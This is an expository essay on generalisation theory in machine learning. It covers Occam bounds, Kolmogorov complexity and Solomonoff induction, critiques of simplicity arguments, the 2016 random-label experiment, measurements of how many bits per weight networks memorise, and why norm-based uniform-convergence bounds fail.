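Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved the first version for PAC learning. They were dealing with a practical difficulty. A natural strategy is to return the shortest rule that agrees with all the examples, but for some classes finding that rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time on large problems. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) explain in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, the 1987 paper therefore settled for less. An Occam algorithm must run in a reasonable (polynomial) time and return a rule with no training errors, but this rule can be longer than the true one. Its length in bits can be up to

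(length of the true rule)^c × n^α

where n is the number of examples, c is a constant of at least 1, and α is at least 0 but below 1. The theorem states that any class with an Occam algorithm is PAC learnable in polynomial time.

The proof relies on the fact that only about 2^L rules have descriptions of at most L bits. The finite-class bound for perfect rules therefore gives a test error of at most about (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. Suppose the true rule has 100 bits, c is 1 and α is ½. With 10,000 examples, the algorithm may return a rule of 10,000 bits, and the bound is 69%, which is useless. With a million examples, it may return a rule of 100,000 bits, and the bound is 6.9%. The bound keeps falling because the permitted length grows more slowly than the sample. α must be less than 1 because otherwise a learner could meet the definition by storing the training labels.

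### Splitting the failure probability

The 1987 theorem assumes that some rule in the class gets every label right. A more general bound allows training errors and covers infinitely many rules at once. The finite-class bound gives every hypothesis an equal share of the failure probability δ, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. The Occam bound uses unequal shares:

1. Before seeing the data, give each hypothesis h a weight w(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1.
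2. Allow h a failure probability of w(h) · δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test error of h exceeds its training error by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to w(h) · δ and solving for ε gives √((ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).
3. By the union bound, the probability that any hypothesis at all exceeds its own limit is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ.

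Equal weights of 1/|H| give back the finite-class bound. The Kolmogorov version, which Goldblum and colleagues use, sets w(h) = 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length of the shortest program that computes h. Then ln(1/w(h)) equals K(h) · ln 2, and with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((K(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The weights have to add up to at most 1. There are 2^L strings of length L, so if every string could be a program, each length could contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum would be infinite. We therefore allow only self-delimiting programs, which means that no program is the beginning of another. If we toss a coin for each bit, the tosses spell out a particular program of length L with probability 2^(−L). They can never spell out two different programs, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Self-delimiting programs are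 slightly longer, by at most about 2 · log₂ K(h) bits. In the rest of this section, K refers to the self-delimiting version.

Although the weights are called a prior, the bound holds even if they don't reflect anyone's beliefs. A researcher who expects the true rule to be very long can still use them.

### What the bound gives for 50,000 examples

The table shows the square-root term, or penalty, for 50,000 examples at 99% confidence.

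| Length of the rule's description | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 2.7% |
| 1,000 bits | 8.4% |
| 10,000 bits | 26.3% |
| 100,000 bits | 83.3% |
| 144,263 bits | 100% |
| 52.8 million bits | 1,913% |

A 1,000-bit rule that gets 5% of the training examples wrong therefore has a test error of at most about 13.4%. For short rules with no training errors, the version of the bound without the square root is much tighter. It limits test error to 1.4% at 1,000 bits and 13.9% at 10,000.

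Fifty thousand yes/no labels take 50,000 bits to write out. A rule of that length has a penalty of 59%, higher than the error rate of a coin toss, and the penalty falls below 50% only for rules shorter than about 36,000 bits. The bound is therefore informative only when the rule is considerably shorter than the list of labels it reproduces, so it gives no guarantee for a learner that memorises its data.

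The last row of the table is for a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits. The penalty is calculated from this encoding, and the network's shortest description may take far fewer bits.

Nobody can compute K(h), but any upper limit on it, such as the size of a compressed network plus the decompressor, still gives a valid, though looser, bound. Researchers have obtained informative bounds for some large networks this way. They must either fix the file format before seeing the training data or count the bits needed to specify which format they chose. Picking the best of 1,000 formats adds about 10 bits, which is negligible.

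### Solomonoff's theory of induction

The weights 2^(−K(h)) are closely related to the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that a general-purpose computer's output begins with x when coin tosses supply its program. Coin tosses are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one, so a string with a short program gets a higher probability. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit after x by comparing the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1.

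Sterkenburg derives the main guarantee for Solomonoff induction in one line. The universal prior is a weighted mixture of predictors, so the probability it gives any sequence is at least each predictor's weight times the probability that predictor gives. Taking logarithms shows that the total log loss of Solomonoff induction exceeds the predictor's by at most log₂(1/weight) bits. For a predictor with a 1,000-bit program, this is about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. If that predictor always gives the true next bit probability 1, Solomonoff induction gives the true next bit a probability of ½ or less at most about 1,000 times, because each such occasion adds at least one bit to its loss. The guarantee holds for every sequence and, unlike the Occam bound, doesn't need independent examples, but no computer can run Solomonoff induction.

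The prior is called universal because it is never much worse than any other prior that a computer can evaluate. Suppose another prior takes 2,000 bits to describe and gives some rule a weight of 2^(−500). A program can contain the description of that prior followed by a 500-bit code for the rule, so K(h) is at most about 2,500 bits. With 50,000 examples, the penalty for this rule is 5.9% under that prior and at most about 13.2% under the universal one.

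### Do the favoured rules have to be simple?

In the note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) accepts the theorem but rejects how people use it. Shalizi argues that the proof works because there are few short binary strings. A learner that finds a good rule among the short ones has searched a small space, and it would get the same guarantee from any equally small collection of elaborate rules.

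Shalizi lists all possible rules in alphabetical order and keeps only those with serial numbers m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples n. There are about n / ln n such primes. A rule with a true error rate of q classifies all n examples correctly with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By the union bound, the chance that any kept rule with an error rate of q or more does so is at most about n(1 − q)ⁿ / ln n, which falls rapidly as n grows. For n = 50,000 there are 5,133 primes, and a kept rule with no training errors has a test error of at most 0.026% at 99% confidence. Yet most of these rules are enormously long programs. The one for m = 7 takes about 2.3 million bits.

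These rules are simpler than Shalizi supposed. A short program can compute the number 7^(7^7), find that entry in the list and run it, so the rule's Kolmogorov complexity is small. But the example can easily be repaired by using 5,133 tables filled with coin tosses as the rules instead. Almost certainly none of these tables has a description much shorter than itself, yet the guarantee is exactly the same if the tables exist before the training data. So Shalizi's main point, that the bound requires the favoured rules to be few, still holds.

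Ebtekar and colleagues give a smaller example, again using functions on the numbers 0–18 with remainders after division by 19. One class contains the 361 functions of the form ax + b, and the other contains the 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Both classes get the same bound on the gap, so the bound does not favour the straight lines. If the true function is f(x) = x, the first class contains it, and every function in the second class is wrong on at least 16 of the 19 inputs, because a cubic can coincide with a straight line in at most three places. If the true function is one of the cubics, the reverse holds.

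Sterkenburg reaches a similar conclusion about Solomonoff induction. Its guarantee holds because the universal prior gives every predictor in the mixture some weight. One can construct exactly the same family of priors without fair coin tosses, and the weights then no longer correspond to program lengths in the same way. Sterkenburg finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds to the explanation.

Shalizi has two further objections. The first is that Occam's razor is supposed to help find the truth, but a model known to be wrong sometimes predicts better than the correct one, for example when the correct one has too many quantities to estimate from the data. The second is that the razor should be judged as a method, which requires explaining why choosing the simplest theory that fits leads to the truth better than choosing the one whose statement contains the fewest letters "e". The Occam bound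 doesn't explain this, since a prior built around the letter "e" would give an equally valid bound. For someone who only wants accurate predictions, the objection about truth matters less than the one about fewness.

### Anti-Occam algorithms

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann (2020) turned the same observation into a theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*. The theorem is very similar to the 1987 one but, read in the same way, would justify preferring more complex hypotheses. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, an Occam algorithm considers only the C simplest hypotheses, for some number C, and Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithm considers only the C most complex ones. Both need the same number of examples, because the proof uses only the number of hypotheses, C.

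Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses to choose. Complexity here means description length, and in many languages a rule has infinitely many descriptions, with no longest one. One could count only the shortest description of each rule, but finding it is NP-hard for some classes. In a later comment, Shalizi finds this reply unfair to Herrmann. Anti-Occam algorithms seem well defined to Shalizi once a language is fixed, and Occam algorithms depend on the language too.

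It matters more whether the restricted set contains a rule that fits the data. An Occam algorithm's set always contains the true rule, because the length limit is never less than the true rule's length. A set chosen in some other way contains the true rule only by luck or through prior knowledge. With 50,000 different inputs, the chance that any of the 5,133 coin-toss tables matches a given labelling is at most 5,133 in 2^50,000, so the learner will almost certainly find no rule to which the guarantee applies.

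Short rules are a convenient place to start because descriptions have a minimum length, so a learner can begin there and allow longer ones until some rule fits. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis acknowledge that any other numbering with a lowest value would work in principle. They agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and they regard Occam algorithms as practical tools. They point out that the 1987 paper built on work by Judea Pearl, who had written in 1978 that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They consider the 1987 paper's remarks about Occam's razor "decorative prose", writing that gives technical results a wider context and that specialists know not to take literally.

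Herrmann also argued that it would be more interesting to prove the converse, that whatever is learnable is learnable by an Occam algorithm. Board and Pitt had proved a partial converse in 1990, for classes in which a rule plus a list of exceptions is still a rule in the class. Roughly, one runs any efficient PAC learner and then lists its few training errors as exceptions, which gives a rule that fits the training data perfectly and isn't much longer. The rule length they permitted depended on the failure probability δ, and Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed this dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. The converse shows that Occam algorithms exist for these classes, but not that they learn better than other algorithms.

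### Simple classes and the value of an ordering

Sterkenburg has tried to defend part of Occam's razor by applying it to classes of rules. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument* (2023) starts from the theorem that a class has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite. VC dimension is a reasonable measure of a class's simplicity, and it doesn't depend on the language used to describe the rules. Anyone who wants uniform convergence therefore has to choose a simple class. This advice is of limited use for modern networks, whose classes are extremely rich.

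A sequel, Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor: Regularization* (2025), covers richer collections of rules. The user arranges classes of rules in a sequence, usually from simple to complex, and gives each class a weight. The learner then picks the rule that minimises the training error plus a penalty that depends on the VC dimension and weight of the rule's class. The Occam bound is the extreme case where every class contains a single rule, so only the weights differ.

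The guarantee is better if good rules happen to be early in the sequence, but Sterkenburg argues that this does not make a preference for early classes circular. On this argument, the preference is worth having even without assuming that the world is simple in the chosen sense, because it can gain a lot and lose only a little. With 100 nested classes of VC dimensions 1 to 100, treating them as one big class gives a penalty proportional to √(100 + ln(1/δ)). Using the sequence with equal weights makes the penalty proportional to √(k + ln 100 + ln(1/δ)) for a rule from the k-th class. At 95% confidence, this penalty is 44% lower if the best rule first appears in the 25th class, and only 2% higher if it first appears in the 100th.

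Under the Occam bound, if 2^10,000 rules have equal weights, each has a penalty of 26.3% with 50,000 examples. Weighting the rules by length instead reduces the penalty for a 1,000-bit rule to about 8.4% and raises the penalty for a 10,000-bit rule by less than 0.04 percentage points.

Sterkenburg adds that learners can usually tell when they have been unlucky. If the selected rule has a high training error or comes from a late class, the sequence probably didn't suit the task, and the user can look for another one. (The user would need fresh data to get a guarantee for the new sequence.)

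This is a good argument for having some order of preference. It doesn't single out any particular order, as Sterkenburg accepts, so it leaves Shalizi's question about the letter "e" open. Sterkenburg quotes Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". The bound requires the user to choose the order before seeing the training sample. Otherwise, the user could wait for the data, pick any complicated rule that fits them, and put it first in the order.

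### The choice of programming language

The choice of language can greatly change the Occam bound because description lengths depend on it. Suppose an interpreter that translates one language into another takes 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. A rule of 1,000 bits in the first language may need 101,000 bits in the second. With 50,000 examples, the penalty is 8.4% in the first language and 84% in the second. With 50 million examples, the penalties are 0.3% and 2.6%, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. But for any fixed amount of data, someone can design a language that makes the difference between the penalties as large as they like.

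Both bounds in this example are true, because the Occam bound holds for any language as long as the choice doesn't depend on the training sample. People can therefore use whichever language they expect to give the shorter description. The problem is more serious for Solomonoff induction, where the language determines the predictions themselves. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls this dependence on the language the theory's main limitation.

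Defenders of Solomonoff induction often reply that the choice of language stops mattering with enough data, because the universal priors of any two languages give each other some weight and so their predictions almost always converge. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite Sven Neth's 2023 objection that real predictors can only approximate the universal prior, which no computer can evaluate exactly, and that these approximations need not converge. By Putnam's argument, every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence, and two approximations may fail on different sequences and disagree forever. So a defender can't use the ideal method to solve the problem of language and then use its approximations to solve the problem of computability. The Occam bound avoids this dilemma because it doesn't require two languages to agree, and any compressor gives a valid upper limit on K.

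Ebtekar and colleagues try to make the choice of language less arbitrary by measuring description length relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to. Formally, this is a general-purpose computer that can look things up in a fixed store of data, such as a snapshot of the web. In their example, one can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out in full, sending a compressed file, giving a short download command to someone with Internet access, or naming the play to someone who knows where to find a copy. Likewise, if the learner already has an interpreter for some programming language, using that language adds only the few bits needed to point to the interpreter.

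More stored data doesn't always make things easier to describe. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book would be about as long as the book itself, so having the library wouldn't make the description shorter.

In the Occam bound, one can likewise replace K(h) with the length of the shortest program that computes h with access to the store, as long as the contents of the store don't depend on the training sample. The program for a published network then needs to be no longer than a download command, and a modified version needs only the command plus a description of the changes. This bound doesn't apply, however, if the published network was trained on the same examples. Two learners with different stores will still get different bounds for the same rule. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this dependence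 because the store reflects what a learner knows, whereas the choice among infinitely many possible programming languages is arbitrary.

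## The random-label experiment of 2016

The Occam bound gives each rule its own penalty. Many attempts to explain why neural networks generalise relied instead on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, which give a whole class of rules a single penalty. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested these explanations in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training networks on images with random labels.

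The success of networks with far more weights than training examples was an old puzzle by 2016. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) cites Bartlett (1996) and Neyshabur and co-workers (2014) as having noted it, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it.

### The design and the results

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained several standard kinds of network on the original data and on altered copies:

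- partly corrupted labels, where each label had a fixed probability of being replaced by a random class
- random labels for every image
- shuffled pixels, with the same rearrangement for all images
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image
- Gaussian noise in place of the images

Each image kept its random label throughout training, so a network could in principle learn the labels one by one. The hyperparameters (settings people choose by hand, such as the size of each correction to the weights) were the same as in training on the true labels.

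The table shows the results for networks trained without regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). Inception and AlexNet are designs for image recognition. The multilayer perceptrons are simpler networks with one or three layers of 512 units between input and output.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
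|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Guessing gives 10% on the test images, and no method could do better when the labels are random. Training on random labels still reached high training accuracy and took only a small constant factor longer, which was surprising because Zhang and colleagues had thought it might stall or become much slower. The Inception network's generalisation gap was 14.25 percentage points with true labels and 90.22 with random ones, although the network, images and training procedure were the same.

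The networks also fitted random pixels and Gaussian noise, and started fitting them sooner than random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arbitrary labels are easier to fit to noise images because these differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. When only some of the labels were corrupted, training error was zero at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks therefore learned the pattern in the correct labels and also memorised the corrupted ones.

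The result was similar on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels, again with hyperparameters chosen for the true labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

### The effect of regularisation

One could object that regularisation normally prevents memorisation and the experiment had turned it off. Zhang and colleagues tested three common forms of regularisation. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, data augmentation trains on randomly altered copies of the images, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

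With true labels, random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, all three forms of regularisation together raised it from 59.80% to 77.84%. The gains were useful, but the networks were already far more accurate than chance without regularisation.

With weight decay, Inception and the three-layer perceptron still reached 100% training accuracy on random labels, and the one-layer perceptron reached 99.21%. AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge, which was the only outright failure to fit. AlexNet can represent nearly all of the labels, since it fitted 99.82% of them without weight decay. Zhang and colleagues tried only the default strength for each network, so weaker weight decay might have worked.

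### Why one number has to cover both runs

The problem for a bound based on Rademacher complexity follows in three steps:

1. Rademacher complexity depends on the class of rules and on the inputs, but not on the labels. The Inception network and the photographs were the same in both runs, so the bound on the gap is the same too.
2. The bound holds however the labels arise, including by random draw. The gap with random labels was 90.22 points. Unless the sample was extremely unlucky, the bound must be at least that large.
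3. The same number is therefore all that the bound offers for the network trained on true labels. It cannot guarantee an error below 90.22%, and guessing already achieves 90%. The network's measured error was 14.25%.

The same reasoning applies to VC dimension, which does not even depend on the particular inputs. For a rough estimate, we can use the number of weights in place of the VC dimension and leave out constants and logarithms. The bound on the gap is then about √(1,649,402 / 50,000), or 570%. Lowering the bound to 10% would take about 165 million photographs.

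Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm rather than the class. It measures how much replacing one training example can change the loss on any example, in the worst case over all training sets. If the change is always small, so is the generalisation gap. Hardt and Recht, who also worked on the experiment, had used this idea with Singer to bound the gap for networks trained for only a few passes over the data.

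Random labels make the worst case very bad. Suppose a photograph of a frog is randomly labelled "truck". If it is in the training set, the trained network outputs "truck", which counts as correct. If another example replaces it, the network has no information about that label and gets it wrong about nine times out of ten. Replacing that one training example can therefore change the error on the photograph from 0% to 100%. Uniform stability covers every possible labelling, so the algorithm's score is just as poor when it trains on true labels. Weaker versions of stability take the data into account, but Zhang and colleagues note that they have been difficult to use.

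Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, ask what one can deduce about a network's test performance from its training performance, and conclude from the experiment that the answer could be "nothing at all". This is right if training accuracy is the only evidence, because it was 100% in both Inception runs. A bound that also uses the labels or the trained weights can still differ between the runs. One approach is to measure the size of the weights or how clearly the network separates the classes, but this has a different difficulty.

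### How much one random labelling proves

To show that the VC dimension is at least 50,000, one would have to fit every possible yes/no labelling of the 50,000 images. Zhang and colleagues fitted one random labelling per run, which is evidence for that bound but not a proof.

The evidence is still strong enough for their argument. Suppose the ten classes are divided into two groups of five, so that a random label is equally likely to fall in either group. If networks of a given shape could fit fewer than 1% of all two-group labellings, a random labelling would have had less than a 1% chance of being one they could fit. If they can fit at least 1%, a standard counting result, the Sauer–Shelah lemma, implies that they can produce every labelling of some set of about 24,700 of the images, which is enough to make the VC bound useless for 50,000 examples.

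For Rademacher complexity, a single labelling is even more informative. Changing one label changes the best achievable score by at most 2/50,000, so the score hardly varies between random labellings. A perfect score on one labelling therefore implies, with more than 99.99% confidence, that the average best score over random labellings is at least 0.98 out of 1.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network can fit every labelling if it has the right shape. For n different inputs of d numbers each, 2n + d weights are enough:

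1. Use d weights to turn each input into a single number, choosing them so that no two inputs get the same number. Sort the inputs by this number.
2. Give the network n hidden units, each with a threshold. A unit outputs zero below its threshold and the distance above it otherwise. Place one threshold just before each input, so that the first unit responds to all inputs, the second to all but the first, and so on.
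3. Choose the n output weights in order. The first makes the answer for the first input correct. The second corrects the answer for the second input and cannot affect the first, because the second unit is zero there. Continue to the last input.

Suppose three inputs become the numbers 1, 2 and 3, their labels are 1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first output weight must be 2, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. At the second input the first unit contributes 3, so the second weight must be −6 to cancel it. At the third input these two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so the third weight must be 10, which adds 5 and brings the output to 1.

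Each cropped CIFAR-10 image had 2,352 numbers, so this construction needs 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has. But it needs 50,000 hidden units in one layer, so it doesn't directly cover the networks in the experiment. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, while the experiment showed that ordinary training finds weights that fit random labels.

### The Occam bound on random labels

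The Occam bound depends on the description length of the trained network, which can differ between the two runs. As calculated earlier, 50,000 random labels in ten classes almost never have a description much shorter than 166,096 bits. A network that fits them all must therefore take about that many bits to describe, or more. At 99% confidence, the penalty is at least about

√( (166,096 × 0.693 + 4.6) / 100,000 ) = 1.07

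or 107%. The bound correctly gives no guarantee for the network that memorised random labels. More random data would not help, because the labels' length grows in proportion to the number of examples. With C classes the penalty stays at about √(ln C / 2), which is 59% for two classes and 186% for a thousand. In every case it is larger than the error rate of guessing.

A network trained on true labels may have a shorter description. If someone compresses the network to 10,000 bits without adding training errors, the same formula bounds its test error at 26.3%. The bound can therefore distinguish the two runs, but only if someone finds a short description. Without compression, the penalty is about 1,900% for both.

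Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites evidence that the separation occurs in practice. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The penalty in these bounds depends on how far the learned solution departs from a prior. They obtained an informative bound with the real data and a vacuous one with noisy data. Lotfi and co-workers later proved, at 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

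Zhang and colleagues published an expanded version in 2021, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. It proposes that a quantity cannot be a good measure of generalisation if it takes the same value on natural and randomised data. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. Training time, for example, also differs between the two kinds of data, but longer training does not in itself explain why a network generalises badly.

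### Did generalisation need rethinking?

Wilson argues that it "never did". The original paper had concluded that nobody had yet discovered a precise formal measure under which such enormous models are simple. Wilson answers that Kolmogorov complexity is such a measure, and that the Occam bound, which Wilson calls the countable hypothesis bound, had been available for decades. The 2021 version contains only one sentence on PAC-Bayes bounds.

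Wilson also argues that the result is not peculiar to neural networks. One counterexample is a polynomial of degree 150, trained with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each higher power. It fits smooth curves reasonably well, because it uses the low powers where they are enough, and it can fit pure noise exactly. Another is a Gaussian process, a method that predicts from similarities to the training examples. On CIFAR-10 with partly altered labels, it fits the training data without error, and its test accuracy declines steadily as more labels change, as in the 2016 experiment.

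The 2016 paper had reported a similar result for kernel methods, which also predict from similarities and are trained by solving one system of linear equations. These methods can fit any labels exactly. When they fit the true labels exactly, their test error on MNIST was 1.2% without preprocessing, and regularisation did not reduce it. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 46% from raw pixels and 17% after preprocessing with a random, untrained network.

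Zhang and colleagues considered whether small weights might explain these results. In a linear model with more weights than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the labels perfectly. Gradient training that starts from zero reaches the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights. But preprocessing MNIST differently halved the test error while raising the norm of the weights from 220 to 390, so smaller weights did not predict better generalisation.

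Wilson is right that the theorem existed and that it doesn't conflict with the experiment. But the theorem alone doesn't show that the bound is informative for a given neural network. That takes a calculation, and the examples Wilson cites for neural networks date from 2017 onwards. Wilson acknowledges that informative bounds for large networks trained in the ordinary way appeared somewhat later still. The bound also takes the short description as given. It doesn't explain why training should produce compressible networks or why larger networks seem to be more compressible, which Wilson calls an open question.

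Researchers' backgrounds affected how surprising they found the experiment. Wilson quotes the physicist David MacKay, who wrote in 1995 that Bayesians commonly fit models with more parameters than data points. The result was a serious setback for researchers who hoped to show that the whole class of trainable networks was simple in some sense. In the 2026 essay *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say*, Lawrence Chan writes that the experiment showed no such argument could explain generalisation. That seems correct for any complexity measure that ignores the labels, but it doesn't extend to measures of the particular network that training produced. Chan has also become less pessimistic about deep learning theory more broadly, and in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* reports finding parts of the work on infinitely wide or deep networks more interesting than expected.

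### How learning differs on real and random data

Networks can memorise their training data, which raises the question of whether they do so on real data too. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for differences between training on real data and training on noise.

They first trained a network for one pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. This makes sense if training on real data finds shared patterns, since some examples fit those patterns better than others. If training stored each example separately, we would expect it to learn them all about equally well.

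Arpit and colleagues then measured how strongly each example influenced later training. In a set of 1,000 shrunken images of digits, only a minority of real examples had a large influence, whereas nearly all random ones did. Adding examples also lengthened training much more for noise than for real data. This again suggests sharing, because a new photograph of a cat is partly redundant once the network has learned what cats look like, while a new random label never is.

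Arpit and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from datasets in which some of the labels were random. Accuracy on clean held-out data peaked before training accuracy became high, and then fell. So the networks learned the general pattern first and memorised the wrong labels afterwards. During memorisation, more and more images lay so close to a decision boundary that a tiny change to their pixels would change the network's answer, which the researchers take as a sign of a more complex function.

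Arpit and colleagues also qualify the 2016 paper's findings on regularisation. They found that dropout in particular could greatly slow the memorisation of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. This is compatible with the earlier findings, since a technique can slow memorisation without preventing it. The experiments used small image collections, and they show the order in which networks learn but not why they learn in that order. Arpit and colleagues say it is unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalise, and conclude that no measure of capacity that ignores the dataset is likely to explain it.

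### How many bits a network can memorise

Later work adapted the random-label test to measure capacity. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style language models on strings of 64 random tokens, the units of text these models process. There were 2,048 possible tokens, so each string contains exactly 704 bits. If someone can use a trained model to compress a string to 200 bits, the model must have stored 504 bits about it, because random strings contain no pattern to learn.

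The models memorized small collections of strings completely. As the collections grew, the total amount memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization. These figures are lower limits on capacity, since a better training method might store more.

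Other measurements vary with the method:

| Source | What the model stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | invented facts | about 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, small added modules | random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Song and Ye | random answers to short inputs | about 0.785 |

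*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight in its survey of earlier work. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) show that the amount stored depends on the training budget. The same model stored 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. They also measured LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. Adapters of nearly equal size stored 2.03 or 3.06 bits per weight, depending on which part of the model they modified, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine capacity.

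The small Inception network of 2016 needed to store only 166,096 bits in its 1,649,402 weights, or 0.1 bits per weight. It is a different kind of network from a language model, but even at the lowest figure in the table it could have stored nearly eight times as much, so its success on random labels is not surprising in hindsight.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, asked whether a model with enough room to memorise will do so. They trained small networks, similar in design to language models, on half of all the problems in division modulo a prime number. For the prime 113, random answers to the training problems would contain about 43,300 bits, which they estimated a network of about 55,000 weights could memorise. Networks well above this size still generalised without delay. If spare capacity led to memorisation, they should have memorised first and generalised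 later, if at all.

Song and Ye argue that the outcome depends on whether the network memorises the answers or finds the rule faster. Memorising takes much longer when the data nearly fill the network's capacity. By their fitted formula, a network needs about 3,100 passes over the data to memorise random answers that take up half its capacity, and about 37 for answers that take up a tenth. A moderately large network can find the rule for division before it memorises the answers. A much larger one memorises first, and its test accuracy rises only long after its training accuracy, a delay known as grokking. The network size at which the two speeds are equal correlates with the size at which the delay appears, though with a consistent offset.

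Morris and colleagues observed a different pattern with ordinary text. Their models began to improve on new text only once the training data exceeded the models' capacity. The difference may be because division, unlike text, has a short exact rule, but neither experiment tests this.

Unlike the image classifiers of 2016, a large language model can have too little capacity to fit random data on the scale of its training set. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of the size of its training data. The 2016 argument against class-wide bounds therefore doesn't apply directly to this model. However, those bounds still assume that examples are independent, and successive words in a text are not.

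## A classifier that generalises although uniform convergence fails

After the random-label experiment, theorists published many bounds that depend on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights or how clearly it separates the classes. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of these bounds grew as the training set grew. They also proved that uniform convergence, the method behind nearly all these bounds, cannot explain why certain classifiers generalise.

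### A bound based on norms and margins

A well-known example is the 2017 bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. It uses three measurements of the trained network:

- The margin on an example is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any other class.
- The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch the difference between two inputs.
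- The distance from initialisation is how far training has moved the weights from their random starting values.

For any chosen margin γ, the test error is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a penalty. Without constants and logarithms, the penalty is

(size of the inputs × product of the layers' spectral norms × relative distance from initialisation) / (γ × √n)

where n is the number of training examples. The product of the spectral norms limits how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes. If the scores change slowly and the margins are large, slightly different weights give the same answers, so the bound has fewer really different networks to cover. Dividing by γ stops anyone from improving the bound just by shrinking the weights, because smaller weights also give smaller margins.

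### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on 128 to 32,768 handwritten digits from MNIST. They stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that they could compare networks trained on different amounts of data.

Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), or about 11-fold over the whole range. The Bartlett bound and a similar one by Neyshabur and co-workers rose at least as fast as n^0.68, or about 43-fold. The √n in the denominator should have reduced the penalty 16-fold, but the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n and more than cancelled that reduction. The bounds were already far above 100%, and they also moved in the wrong direction as the amount of data increased.

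Measuring distance from a better centre than the initialisation would not have solved the problem. Nagarajan and Kolter trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on separate samples, and the distance between the two networks in each pair also grew with n. Choosing a larger γ did not solve it either. In a similar experiment on artificial data, described in their blog post for Kolter's research group, Locus Lab, they set γ to the median margin. The first term of the bound is then already 50%, yet the penalty still rose over most of the range of n.

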